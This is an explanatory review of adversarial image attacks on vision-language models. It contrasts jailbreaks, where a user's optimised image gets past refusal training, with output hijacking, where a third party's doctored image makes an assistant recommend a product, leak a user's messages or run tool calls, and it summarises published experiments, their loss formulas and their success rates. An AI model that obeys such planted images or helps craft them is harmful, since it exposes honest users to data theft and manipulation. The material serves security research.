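# Output Hijacking and Refusal Bypass as Separate Threats to Multimodal Models

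## How images enter a model's input, and who supplies them

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Some of that text can be commands to other software, so a VLM can search the web or send an email as well as describe a photograph. An attacker can use the images a VLM receives to make it misbehave, and people in two different positions have reason to try.

In refusal bypass, better known as a jailbreak, a model's own user makes it comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to poison a neighbour, and it refuses. He runs a holiday photograph through a program that alters the pixels, uploads the result with the same question, and gets an answer. He supplied the image himself and knows that it was altered.

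Suppose a woman asks her assistant to find a second-hand bicycle, and it opens a sales page where a seller has posted a doctored photograph. The photograph enters the model's input with the rest of the page. The assistant then recommends that seller's bicycle above all the others, or forwards her inbox to an address she has never seen. She asked for nothing harmful and doesn't know that anything is wrong. This is output hijacking, in which a third party makes a model produce output of the third party's choosing while it serves a user who did not ask for that output.

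Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) described both settings in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, calling them "malicious user" and "malicious third-party". They did not distinguish between the two in their experiments, because they wanted to learn how badly a model could behave in the worst case, whoever the attacker was.

### From pixels to vectors

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. A language model processes a sequence of vectors (long lists of numbers), one for each token (a word or piece of a word). A VLM therefore needs a component that converts pixel values into vectors. Most current VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a projection layer and a language model, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making them more efficient.

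The Qwen models, a family of VLMs from the Chinese company Alibaba, are an example of how the parts fit together. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that cuts the picture into squares 14 pixels wide and computes features that describe the contents. The projection layer, a small network, then compresses each two-by-two block of neighbouring squares into a single vector. The next generation keeps this step, and according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the vector has the same length as the ones the language model uses internally. In Qwen2.5-VL, each of these "visual tokens" therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels, and a picture of 1,120 by 840 pixels becomes 1,200 tokens.

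After that nothing special happens. The visual tokens go into the model's context (all the text and images it has before it when it answers, including standing instructions and earlier messages) in the same way as the vector for any word, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it in a summary of the Qwen design. The language model then writes its reply one token at a time. If V stands for the image vectors, T for the text vectors and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the reply, the probability of a whole reply Y is

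p(Y | V, T) = p(y₁ | V, T) × p(y₂ | V, T, y₁) × p(y₃ | V, T, y₁, y₂) × …

V, like T, appears in every factor, so altering the image can change any word of the reply. It can also change a tool call, which is structured output that software executes, such as a command to send an email or write a file.

Designs differ in detail. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them directly to the first three layers of the language model. The later Qwen3.5 was trained on mixed text, images and video from the start, but its visual tokens still enter the same stream as the language tokens, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). Companies that sell closed models publish much less. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2023 that OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4 handled images, so outsiders largely infer how closed systems work from open ones.

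### Why nothing marks an instruction as an instruction

Older software mostly solved a related problem, SQL injection. If a website pasted a visitor's input into a database command, the visitor could take over the database by typing command language. The fix was to send the command and the input separately, so that the database engine never treats the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this fix can't be applied to language models, because a model only predicts the next token in a sequence and has no separate categories for commands and data. Applications typically join the task description and the outside material into one input for the model. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) observes that nothing prevents the outside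 material from containing instructions of its own.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a theorem. Their starting point is that one table converts every token into its vector. The word "write" gets the same vector in an operator's instructions as in a stranger's email, and no tag travels with it to record where it came from. They then ask how well any detector could recover the source of a vector. If trusted and untrusted vectors are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

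P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two populations of vectors lie: 0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 even a perfect detector errs 5% of the time. For raw word vectors the overlap is certain. Deeper in the network each vector has absorbed information from its neighbours, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. So their argument rules out a guarantee. It leaves room for a trained model that separates the two very well in practice, and it exempts systems in which something outside the model decides which actions may run.

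Their formal model covers text. Image vectors come from a separate encoder, and some designs put special markers before and after them, so a VLM may well be able to distinguish an image from text. But this identifies only the medium, not who made the image. The user's own screenshot and the bicycle seller's photograph pass through the same encoder and projection layer, with no record of who made either one.

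Developers add labels to show where each message begins and whose it is, and they train models to respect them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that attackers have got models to follow planted instructions despite training on separators, and that images, video and audio extend the problem.

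### The four parties

Whose material is in the context, then? Usually that of several people:

- The developer trains the model and sets the rules that nobody else may override. OpenAI and Anthropic are developers.
- The operator is the business or person who builds an application on the model. Operators write the standing instructions, and they normally choose which tools the model can call.
- The user types the requests and uploads files. An honest user is one with a legitimate task who does not know that someone has tampered with an input.
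- A third party is none of these, but can place content where the model will read it: a web page, an email, a photograph in a listing. Normally a third party controls that content and nothing else, and does not write the user's question or the operator's instructions.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, calls the operator the "developer", meaning the customer who builds on the model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a similar document for the Claude models, uses "operator" and "user" in the sense above. It also makes clear that these are roles, so a programmer who builds an application and then uses it is both an operator and a user.

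OpenAI and Anthropic both rank the parties. OpenAI puts its own rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's. Images, quoted text and tool results have no authority by default, and the model should ignore instructions inside them unless one of those three parties has delegated authority to them, as a user does by uploading a photo of a recipe and asking for help following it. Anthropic says Claude should treat instructions inside documents, search results and similar inputs as information, not as commands it must obey. If a user shares an email that contains orders, Claude should take that fact into account and act on what the user wants.

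These are statements of intent, and OpenAI adds that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. Following the rules also depends on knowing whose words are whose. The input path does not supply that information, so the model has to work it out from labels and context.

The person who uploads an image may not have made it. An honest user can save a doctored picture from a website and upload it to the model. The picture is then part of her message, just as the doctored photograph was part of the message from the man who wanted the poison.

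### Optimised images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a neural network do the wrong thing. For about a decade, most research on adversarial examples concerned image classifiers, where the attacker wanted a wrong label. With a vision-language model (VLM), the attacker can instead try to make the model output a particular piece of text. An optimised image has pixels that a program has adjusted to cause a chosen model behaviour.

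The method works because the probabilities of the reply are a smooth function of the pixel values. Someone who has the model's weights (its learned numbers) can therefore compute whether slightly raising each pixel value makes the desired reply more or less likely. The program changes all the values slightly in the direction that makes the reply more likely, then repeats the process.

Researchers often cap the change so that the picture still looks normal. This cap, the perturbation budget, is the largest change the program may make to any pixel value. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, a budget of ε means that

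|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i.

Papers write ε as a fraction such as 8/255 because image software commonly rescales the range 0–255 to 0–1. A limit of 8/255 is eight steps on the original scale, or about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately, so all 150,528 values in a small image of 224 by 224 pixels may change at once.

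Not every study sets a budget. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) made some images from an ordinary photograph under a budget and others from random noise without one. Carlini and colleagues reported the overall distance between the two pictures, so their figures are not comparable with a per-pixel budget.

Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can see. In a white-box attack, they have the model's weights and can compute the adjustments to the image directly. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public. In a black-box attack, they do not have the weights, so they commonly build the image on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. The same term is used when an image works with questions other than those it was made for.

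Pixels suit this procedure much better than words do. There is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog", so a program searching for an adversarial sentence has to swap whole tokens rather than adjust them gradually. Pixel values also come in steps, but the steps are small enough to treat as continuous.

Qi and colleagues compare the number of possible image and text inputs. A 224 by 224 pixel image fills 32 token positions in MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM, and can take about 10^362,507 different forms. Thirty-two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10^128 sequences. An attacker benefits mainly from having a gradient to follow at every point in the image space, since a large space can also be hard to search. When Qi and colleagues ran a text version of their procedure for the same number of rounds, it needed roughly twelve times the computation of the image version.

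Carlini and colleagues found that the text-search methods of 2023 usually missed adversarial word sequences that brute force had already shown to exist. This result reflects the weakness of those methods and doesn't show that text is safe. Pant and colleagues point to text strings that other researchers optimised that same year to turn refusals into compliance.

### Visible text in images

The other technique is visible-text injection, in which the attacker writes legible instructions in the image and the model reads them as text. It requires no optimisation or access to the model's weights.

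A multimodal model can read instructions in an image because developers train it to read text in images, such as receipts and street signs. The Qwen team, for example, trained Qwen3-VL on data that included 30 million samples of text in images from its own collection, about 30 million synthetic samples that added 29 languages, and 3 million PDF documents from the web.

A person who looks closely can read an instruction written in an image, but an optimised image need not contain anything legible and may look like an ordinary photograph if the pixel changes are small. Evidence about one technique does not necessarily apply to the other, because a model trained very well to resist written instructions could still be vulnerable to altered pixels.

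The technique also doesn't reveal who the attacker is. The man with the poison question could write it on a sheet of paper and upload a photograph, and the bicycle seller could use either method. Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection when a third party plants instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or an image. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV for the recruiter's software to follow.

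### Refusal training

After its first training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Developers then train it further. In instruction tuning, they show it example requests paired with the responses they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict which of several responses people prefer, and the developer adjusts the first model towards responses that the second scores highly. Qi and colleagues named these the two most widely applied methods in 2023. This training teaches the model, among other things, to decline certain requests or to give what OpenAI calls a "safe completion", a reply that helps only as far as is safe. Refusal is a learned tendency, stored in the same weights as the model's other behaviour. In the architectures that Pant and colleagues analyse, the same computation produces both the decision to refuse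 and the rest of the reply, using the same context, including the image vectors.

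## Refusal bypass by a user who wants a forbidden answer

Image vectors take part in the computation that produces a refusal, so a user can look for an image that makes refusal less likely. Whether an image had this effect depends on what the model would have done without it. An attack image bypasses a model's refusal of a request u if

- the model refuses u when an ordinary image comes with it,
- the model complies with u when the attack image comes with it, and
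- u is the attacker's own request.

The first condition excludes requests the model would have answered anyway. The last condition excludes the bicycle buyer's case, because she never asked her assistant to forward her inbox.

A model usually picks each token at random according to its probability, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Researchers therefore compare rates. The effect of the image is

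P(comply | attack image, u) − P(comply | ordinary image, u)

and the second term is often well above zero.

A model that doesn't refuse may still fail to comply, because it misreads the image or gives an answer too vague to use. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) sort replies into refusals, misunderstandings, partial compliance and full compliance, and count only full compliance as success. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of Google's open Gemma models, reports that counting every non-refusal as a success overstated harmful results by a factor of two to three when a model faced its own attacks, and six to sixteen when the attacks came from another Gemma generation.

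### What the attacker needs from the model

In a refusal bypass, the attacker is the user, such as someone who wants instructions for poisoning a neighbour. He reads the reply himself and can ask again if it isn't useful. Because he doesn't have to deceive another user, his image doesn't need to look normal unless the company inspects uploads.

The user may ask the model questions, but he bypasses the developer's rule against answering this one. The answer endangers the neighbour, who takes no part in the conversation.

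The model must also contain information worth withholding and be trained to refuse requests for it. A model without information about toxicology can't help a poisoner, even if it never refuses. Qi and colleagues think the word "jailbreaking" means little in earlier studies that drew hateful text from models without refusal training, because those models had no refusals to bypass.

### The founding experiment

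In 2023 Qi and colleagues tried to build a single image that would make a model obey any harmful instruction. They started from 66 hateful sentences, of which 21 attacked a gender, 28 a race and 17 humanity as a whole. They then searched for the image x that minimises

L(x) = Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | x), for i = 1 to 66

where yᵢ is the i-th sentence. The term −log p is zero when the model is certain to produce the sentence, and grows as the sentence becomes less likely. A lower total therefore means that the image makes the collection as a whole more probable. No harmful request appears in the formula. The researchers optimised the image only to bring out those 66 sentences, and paired it with requests afterwards.

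Qi and colleagues tested three open models. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP add vision to Vicuna, a language model that learned to refuse from conversations collected from ChatGPT. The third was a version of LLaVA based on LLaMA-2-Chat, which had gone through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers considered LLaMA-2-Chat the most thoroughly aligned open language model of its day.

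For the main test, they wrote 40 harmful instructions in four categories, sampled ten MiniGPT-4 replies to each, and judged the replies by hand. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained the requested harmful content.

| Image | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
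| Optimised, budget 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Optimised, budget 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Optimised, budget 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Optimised, no budget | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |

Surprisingly, compliance also rose in the middle two columns, even though the 66 sentences were insults and threats, with no disinformation or instructions for crimes. In one demonstration, an image made MiniGPT-4 far more likely to explain how to kill a spouse. The researchers also ran 1,000 harmful prompts from another team's collection. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 9.4% of the replies with a clean image and between 20.7% and 24.7% with the attack images. It found self-harm instructions in a handful of the replies with the attack images and in none with the clean image.

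MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, though. Given an ordinary photograph of a panda, it already complied with half of the requests about violence, and those replies don't count as bypasses under the definition above. The samples are also small. Judging from the percentages, probably only three of the 40 instructions fell into the last column, which would explain why a larger budget seems to weaken the attack there.

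The LLaVA result is harder to dismiss. On 1,225 text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, an automated filter found toxic content in 9.2% of LLaVA's outputs with a clean image and 52.3% with the strongest attack image. The corresponding figures for MiniGPT-4 were 34.8% and 67.2%. More thorough training gave LLaVA a much better starting point, and it stayed ahead of MiniGPT-4 under attack, but an attacker with the weights could still get toxic content from it more than half the time. (The test measures toxicity and not refusal as such, since the prompts ask for a continuation and not for help with a crime.)

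### Why one image works on many requests

Qi and colleagues explain the result by comparing it with prompt tuning, a common technique for adapting a language model to a new task. The developer optimises part of the input instead of changing the weights, which earlier research had found can work about as well as retraining the model. Qi and colleagues argue that optimising an image is technically the same operation, because the image is also part of the input. The 66 sentences then serve as training examples of malicious behaviour, and the model generalises from them as it would from a few examples of any other task.

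This is a reasonable account of why insults can lead to murder instructions, but the evidence for it is behavioural. Later work suggests what might happen inside the model. Azulay and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Arditi and others that refusal in language models depends on a nearly one-dimensional feature of the internal activations. If so, an image that suppresses that feature would weaken refusal of many requests at once. Azulay and colleagues saw something similar in a preliminary analysis of their own attacks on an open model. The images suppressed the refusal signal in the late layers, while the model still processed the dangerous meaning.

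It also helps the attacker that compliance is a loose target. The man with the poison question has no particular wording in mind, and a great many replies would serve him. If C(u) is the set of all replies that comply with u, his chance of success is the sum of their probabilities:

P(comply | x′, u) = Σ p(y | x′, u), over all y in C(u)

An image x′ can bypass a refusal by raising the probability of any harmful answer that would satisfy the user, so a departure from the expected wording usually doesn't matter. When an attacker instead needs one exact sentence of 20 tokens, an image that makes each token 90% likely given the ones before it produces the full sentence only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time.

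Many different images can also bypass refusal. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, found a continuous path of images between two successful attack images for Qwen3-VL-8B. All 21 images that they sampled along the path also worked. Only 12 of 21 plain blends of the two images worked, so not every nearby image succeeds. They optimised for a fixed harmful reply, but a bypass needs only some compliant reply, so the connected region for a bypass should be at least as large.

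A useful attack image has to weaken refusal without impairing the model's understanding of the request. Zhang and colleagues describe images that get past the refusal but distract the model from the request, so that it answers with something harmless or irrelevant.

### Image jailbreaks in 2026

Image jailbreaks still work, but their success depends heavily on the model. Azulay and colleagues tested four kinds of image attack that don't require access to the weights on six recent models. A panel of three models judged the replies, with ties going to the lower score. Two of the judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also among the models attacked. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model answered in full under the most successful of the four attacks on it.

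| Model | One attempt | Best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.6 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.3 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 62.9 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.6 | 48.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.1 | 40.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4 | 14.4 |

Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to images. Their clearest case is Claude Haiku 4.5, where one attack succeeded 40.9% of the time as an image and 10.7% as text. But overall, the image version beat its text counterpart in only 11 of 23 comparisons, and the most effective attack on GPT-5.2, which succeeded 24.5% of the time, used text alone. They attribute some failures of the image attacks to models failing to interpret the picture, and expect such attacks to become stronger as visual reasoning improves.

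In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the image from that of the words. They combined 272 harmful requests with different wordings and ordinary, unoptimised images, then tested all 16,320 combinations on each of 16 models. The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 8.96% and Gemini 3 Flash at 30.50%. GPT-5 also judged the responses, so its own rate may be slightly too low, but the low figures for GPT-5.2 in the other study came from different judges.

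In a separate comparison, the attacks succeeded 34.77% of the time with no image. A blank image raised this to 36.96%, and images relevant to the request raised it to between 43% and 48%. Under the counterfactual definition, only the increase over the no-image rate is attributable to the image, so most of these successes are text jailbreaks. Wording mattered more, as success rates differed by over 40 percentage points between the most and least effective styles. Writing the harmful instruction inside the image lowered the success rate from 50.70% to 40.59%, and misread text explains only a small part of the drop.

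Attackers who have the model's weights succeed much more often. Zhang and colleagues report average success rates for optimised images of 84.01% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 85.77% on InternVL3.5-8B and 97.95% on Gemma 3 12B. Wang and colleagues measured only 19.84% on Qwen3-VL-8B with ordinary images. The studies used different requests, so the gap does not measure exactly how much optimisation adds, but it suggests that a model can resist ordinary images fairly well and still comply when shown an optimised one.

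Zhang and colleagues also attacked two closed models. Their images succeeded more often than FigStep, an older attack that writes the harmful instruction in the picture, by 24.69 percentage points on GPT-5.6 and 27.34 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are differences between two attacks, so they can't be compared directly with the success rates above.

### What the user gains

A success rate doesn't measure how useful a forbidden answer is. In one of the successes that Azulay and colleagues print, GPT-5.2 lists tools for collecting email addresses from websites. All three judges marked the reply as full compliance, but anyone could find such a list with a search engine.

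A user can also download the weights of an open-weight model and retrain it until it stops refusing, which makes a special image unnecessary. Some models never refused in the first place. Qi and colleagues obtained their 66 hateful sentences by asking LLaMA-1, an early model without safety training, and discarding what they didn't need.

This objection is strongest against white-box attacks on open models, because a person with the skill to optimise an image could probably remove the refusals instead. But Qi and colleagues point out that one working image can spread over the internet to people with no technical knowledge, and that companies run online services on open models, where users can supply an image but can't change the weights.

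For closed models the reply is that the user gains access to a better model than he could otherwise have. Suppose performance on some harmful task runs from 0 to 100, the closed model scores F, the jailbreak costs it a share d of that score, and the user's best alternative scores A. He gains

F × (1 − d) − A

With F = 80 and A = 65, a jailbreak that reduces performance by a third is pointless, because the user would score about 53 with it and 65 with the alternative. If the jailbreak reduces performance by only 8%, he scores almost nine points higher than he would with the alternative.

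Jailbreaking can make a model perform worse. Researchers call this loss, d, the jailbreak tax, and it seems to be falling. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) applied 28 text jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured how well the models then answered multiple-choice questions on five benchmarks, chosen as a stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every benchmark than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. Many of the attacks disguise the request in a cipher, which the weaker models often failed to decode.

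So a jailbreak of a more capable model can be worth more because there is more to extract and less of it gets lost. But the gain depends on the gap between F and A, and A rises whenever someone releases a better open-weight model. Zhu and colleagues compared Claude models only with one another, so their results show how small d can be but don't measure A.

Their results may also not hold for harder work. The loss was greater on questions that need reasoning (21.8% on the most demanding benchmark, averaged over all the models) than on those that mostly need recall (12.0% on the least demanding). In a preliminary test on an agentic task, where the model has to carry out a series of steps by itself, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals by an average of 40%. All 28 jailbreaks were text. An optimised image might cause a smaller loss because it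 has no cipher for the model to decode, but it could also interfere with the model's understanding of the request, and Zhang and colleagues describe some images that did.

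## Output hijacking by a third party

The bicycle seller has no question of his own for the model. He wants to determine what it tells a customer who has asked it something else. His doctored photograph hijacks the model's output in a context c if

- the user's request in c is legitimate and doesn't ask for the output in question,
- a third party chose that output, or the rule that determines it,
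- the model produces the output when the attack image is in the context, and
- the model doesn't produce it when an ordinary image is there instead.

The target behaviour is a rule, a function B that maps each context c to the output B(c) the third party wants. He needs a rule because he normally can't see the user's request. The seller, for example, has to post his photograph before he knows whether the buyer will ask about the price or the frame size.

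This definition does not involve refusal. The model may be allowed to recommend the seller's bicycle, but the recommendation is still a hijack if the photograph, rather than the buyer's request, caused it.

Comparing results with those for unaltered images matters as much here as it does for refusal bypass. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, altered pictures so that a model asked to classify them would caption them instead. With a budget of 4/255, the open model Phi-3 captioned the altered pictures 97.60% of the time. But an automated judge also counted 81.37% of its replies to unaltered pictures as captions, because a classification and a caption can look much alike. The alteration therefore accounts for only about 16 percentage points. On Qwen2-VL the rate rose from 24.12% to 85.49%, so the alteration accounts for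 most of the captions there.

### Kinds of target behaviour

| Kind | B(c) | In the bicycle buyer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | The same words for every c | The assistant recommends the seller's bicycle whatever she asked |
| Copied context | Words chosen in advance, with material from c inserted | The reply repeats her private messages |
| Standing false belief | The reply the model would give to c if some false claim were true | The assistant treats the bicycle as an award winner whenever it comes up |
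| Tool call | A command in a format that software accepts | The assistant forwards her inbox |

A tool call is output that software acts on, so this kind overlaps with the others. A command to delete a particular appointment can be fixed text, while a command to email the conversation to a stranger contains copied context. In *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied images that make a model use tools as the attacker chooses, for example to delete calendar events or leak conversations.

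The kinds of output also differ in how much error they tolerate. The buyer will understand a recommendation with a word out of place, and the seller doesn't much care about its exact wording, but software may reject a command because of one wrong character.

### The first demonstrations

In the summer of 2023, two teams showed that an image could make a model's output work against an honest user. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, assumed that the user and the chatbot were benign and that the attacker controlled only a picture or a sound recording. They attacked two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. Writing the instruction legibly in the picture worked on neither model, so they optimised the pixels instead.

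Some of the attack images made the model give a first reply that the attacker had chosen, such as a phishing message. Others used dialog poisoning, which makes the model promise in its first reply to follow a certain instruction. The promise stays in the context and affects everything the model writes afterwards. In one example, LLaVA then talked like a pirate while still answering questions about the picture. However, the attack isn't stealthy, because the user can read the promise.

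Bagdasaryan and colleagues presented these dialogues as proofs of concept. They reported no success rates and put no limit on the changes to the image. They also pointed out that cutting a chatbot off from the internet doesn't protect it, because the user may upload the image herself.

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, measured how often altered photographs made OpenFlamingo, an open VLM, output an attacker's chosen text instead of a caption. They kept the perturbation budget very small, arguing that an honest user would notice a badly distorted picture. With a budget of 1/255, the model output a four-word request to reset a password for 51.66% of the photographs, and with 4/255 it did so for all of them. An eight-word false claim about a vaccination succeeded less often, for 4.00% of the photographs at 1/255 and 83.80% at 4/255.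 In a smaller test at 1/255, ten times as many rounds of optimisation raised the success rate from 56% to 83%.

Each of these attacks altered a photograph so that the model would output one target text when given a standard captioning prompt. They don't show whether the photograph would still produce that text if the user asked about something else.

### Behaviour Matching

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, a paper they had first released in 2023, set out to build images that work on requests the attacker has never seen. Their method, Behaviour Matching, looks for the image x that minimises

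L(x) = Σ ℓ(M(x, c), B(c)), over all c in C

where C is a large collection of sample contexts, M(x, c) is the model's output given the image and the context, and the loss ℓ measures how far that output is from the target. If the target is a plain piece of text, the loss is

ℓ = −log p(B(c) | x, c)

The program adjusts the pixels in the usual way, one batch of sample contexts and their targets at a time. The researchers then test the finished image on contexts they kept out of C.

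Qi and colleagues minimised a similar sum, but without any requests in it. In Behaviour Matching, every term pairs a request with the output the attacker wants for it, so the desired output can depend on what the user wrote.

Bailey and colleagues motivated their attacks with a hypothetical personal assistant that can read private data, browse web pages and send emails. They defined three behaviours in plain text:

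- For the fixed string, B(c) = s for every c, where s is a sentence inviting the user to download a guide from a malware site.
- For the context leak, B(c) = a + c + b, where a and b are the beginning and end of an email command and the plus signs join the pieces together.
- For the jailbreak, B(c) is ideally the reply of the same model without its safety training. An attacker may not have that model, so the researchers used a substitute: a sentence that agrees to the harmful request and restates it.

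Their term "image hijack" covers all three. The jailbreak is a refusal bypass, since the user asks for the harmful answer himself.

### Why a leak is harder than a fixed string

Suppose a third party wants a model to output either the fixed string "The library closes at six." or a leak of the user's message in the form NOTE(message). Two users open the same image.

| Context c | B(c), fixed string | B(c), leak |
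|---|---|---|
| Suggest a name for my tortoise. | The library closes at six. | NOTE(Suggest a name for my tortoise.) |
| How long should I boil an egg? | The library closes at six. | NOTE(How long should I boil an egg?) |

In the fixed string, "closes" always follows "The library". The image only has to make one known sequence of words likely, and the output doesn't have to depend on the user's message.

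With the leak, the word after the opening bracket is "Suggest" for one user and "How" for the other. The image is identical in both cases, and the third party finished it before either user had typed anything, so he can't have encoded the word "tortoise" in it. The image therefore has to make the model copy from its own context, which language models can already do with text. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between outputs that an attacker knows in advance and outputs that he doesn't.

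Longer messages are also harder for an attacker to force, because the model has to output the whole message intact and each additional token is another chance of error. The same is true of any attack that requires an exact output.

### Results on LLaVA

Bailey and colleagues attacked a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. For the fixed-string and leak attacks, they took contexts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 everyday instructions with answers, and tested each image on 1,000 held-out instructions. For the jailbreak, they used a separate set of harmful requests and tested on 100. The table shows success rates in per cent.

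| Input | Fixed string | Context leak | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Budget 1/255 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Budget 2/255 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Budget 4/255 | 94 | 80 | 76 |
| Budget 8/255 | 99 | 73 | 92 |
| Budget 16/255 | 99 | 90 | 92 |
| Budget 32/255 | 100 | 96 | 90 |
| No budget | 100 | 100 | 64 |
| Optimised text, no image | 13.5 | 0 | 82 |

One image, altered by at most 8/255, made the model output the attacker's sentence in reply to 99% of the test instructions, none of which had been used to create the image. Many people would overlook a change this small. With the same limit, the leak attack succeeded 73% of the time.

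All three attacks fail or nearly fail at 2/255 and mostly succeed at 4/255. Schlarmann and Hein got more than half their password captions at 1/255, but they attacked a different model and could fit each image to a single prompt. An image that has to work for 1,000 unseen requests probably needs a larger perturbation.

Each figure comes from one image tested on many requests, so it partly reflects luck in the optimisation. That would explain why the leak did better at 4/255 than at 8/255, since the seven-point gap is too large to come from the choice of 1,000 test instructions alone. To see whether the starting picture mattered, the researchers repeated the leak at 32/255 with five random photographs, each with its own template of meaningless dictionary words in place of the email command. The average success rate was 90%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the leak doesn't depend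 on one particular photograph or on the wording of the command.

The researchers also tried altering only a square patch of the picture, as an attacker might if he controlled part of a web page that the assistant viewed through screenshots. A patch in a fixed place covering 7% of the picture produced the fixed string 95% of the time but the leak only 4% of the time. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, produced the leak 92% of the time. When the patch could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the picture to produce the fixed string reliably (98%), and at that size it never produced the leak. Even a patch covering roughly four fifths of the picture produced the leak only 36% of the time. One would expect this gap between the two behaviours if copying unknown text is harder to induce.

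### How the scoring affects the comparison

The columns of the table measure different things. For fixed-string targets, the researchers counted an attack as a success only if the whole output matched the target exactly, apart from spaces at either end. They reasoned that a garbled web address would be useless and might make the user suspicious.

To count as a leak, the output had to be a valid email command in the right template, with the user's message somewhere in the body. Extra words in the body were allowed, such as "Assistant:" before the copied message, but an output with a slightly wrong command name failed even if it copied the message perfectly.

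The researchers evaluated the jailbreak by reading the replies themselves and judging whether the model had made a "reasonable" effort to do what the user wanted.

The success rates of 73% for leaks and 92% for jailbreaks at 8/255 don't show that a jailbreak is easier by 19 points. Comparisons down a column are safer, because the two attacks were tested on different requests and only one was scored by a standard that allowed for judgement. The 92% also comes from only 100 test requests, so it could easily be a few points off in either direction.

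The drop to 64% in the jailbreak column depends on how success is judged. Without a budget, the program had the most freedom to reach its target, a sentence agreeing to the request. Late in training it matched that target so closely that the model only agreed, restated the request and stopped. Human readers counted these replies as failures because they contained no help, though a test for the target sentence would have counted them as successes. An attacker who wants a fixed string needs this precision, and on that task the unlimited image scored 100%.

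The text baseline's scores also need careful interpretation. Bailey and colleagues used a 2023 method that searches for 32 tokens, usually nonsense, to add to the end of the user's message. It scored 82% on the jailbreak, more than the image attack scored at 4/255 or with no budget. It scored only 13.5% on the fixed string, although most replies contained the target sentence followed by some wrong tokens. Schlarmann and Hein counted any output that contained their target as a success, and by that rule the text attack would have succeeded more than half the time.

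The text search had a 0% success rate on the leak, and its results were far from the target. Replies often included parts of the email command, but on average they were about 94 single-character edits away from the target, compared with about 12 for the fixed string. The same kind of text search could therefore defeat refusals but fail to make the model copy a message into a template. Other text might still cause a leak, because the test covered only one search method and no ordinary written instructions.

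### Making a model act on a false claim

Bailey and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA behave as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. Here it is hard to write down B(c) for thousands of contexts by hand. So they let the model generate the targets itself:

B(c) = M(I, p + c)

where I is an ordinary image and p is a written instruction asserting the false claim. The program then looked for an image that had the same effect without the instruction. It matched the probabilities of all possible next tokens and not just the chosen words, since the claim about the tower makes no visible difference to most answers, such as the capital of the United States.

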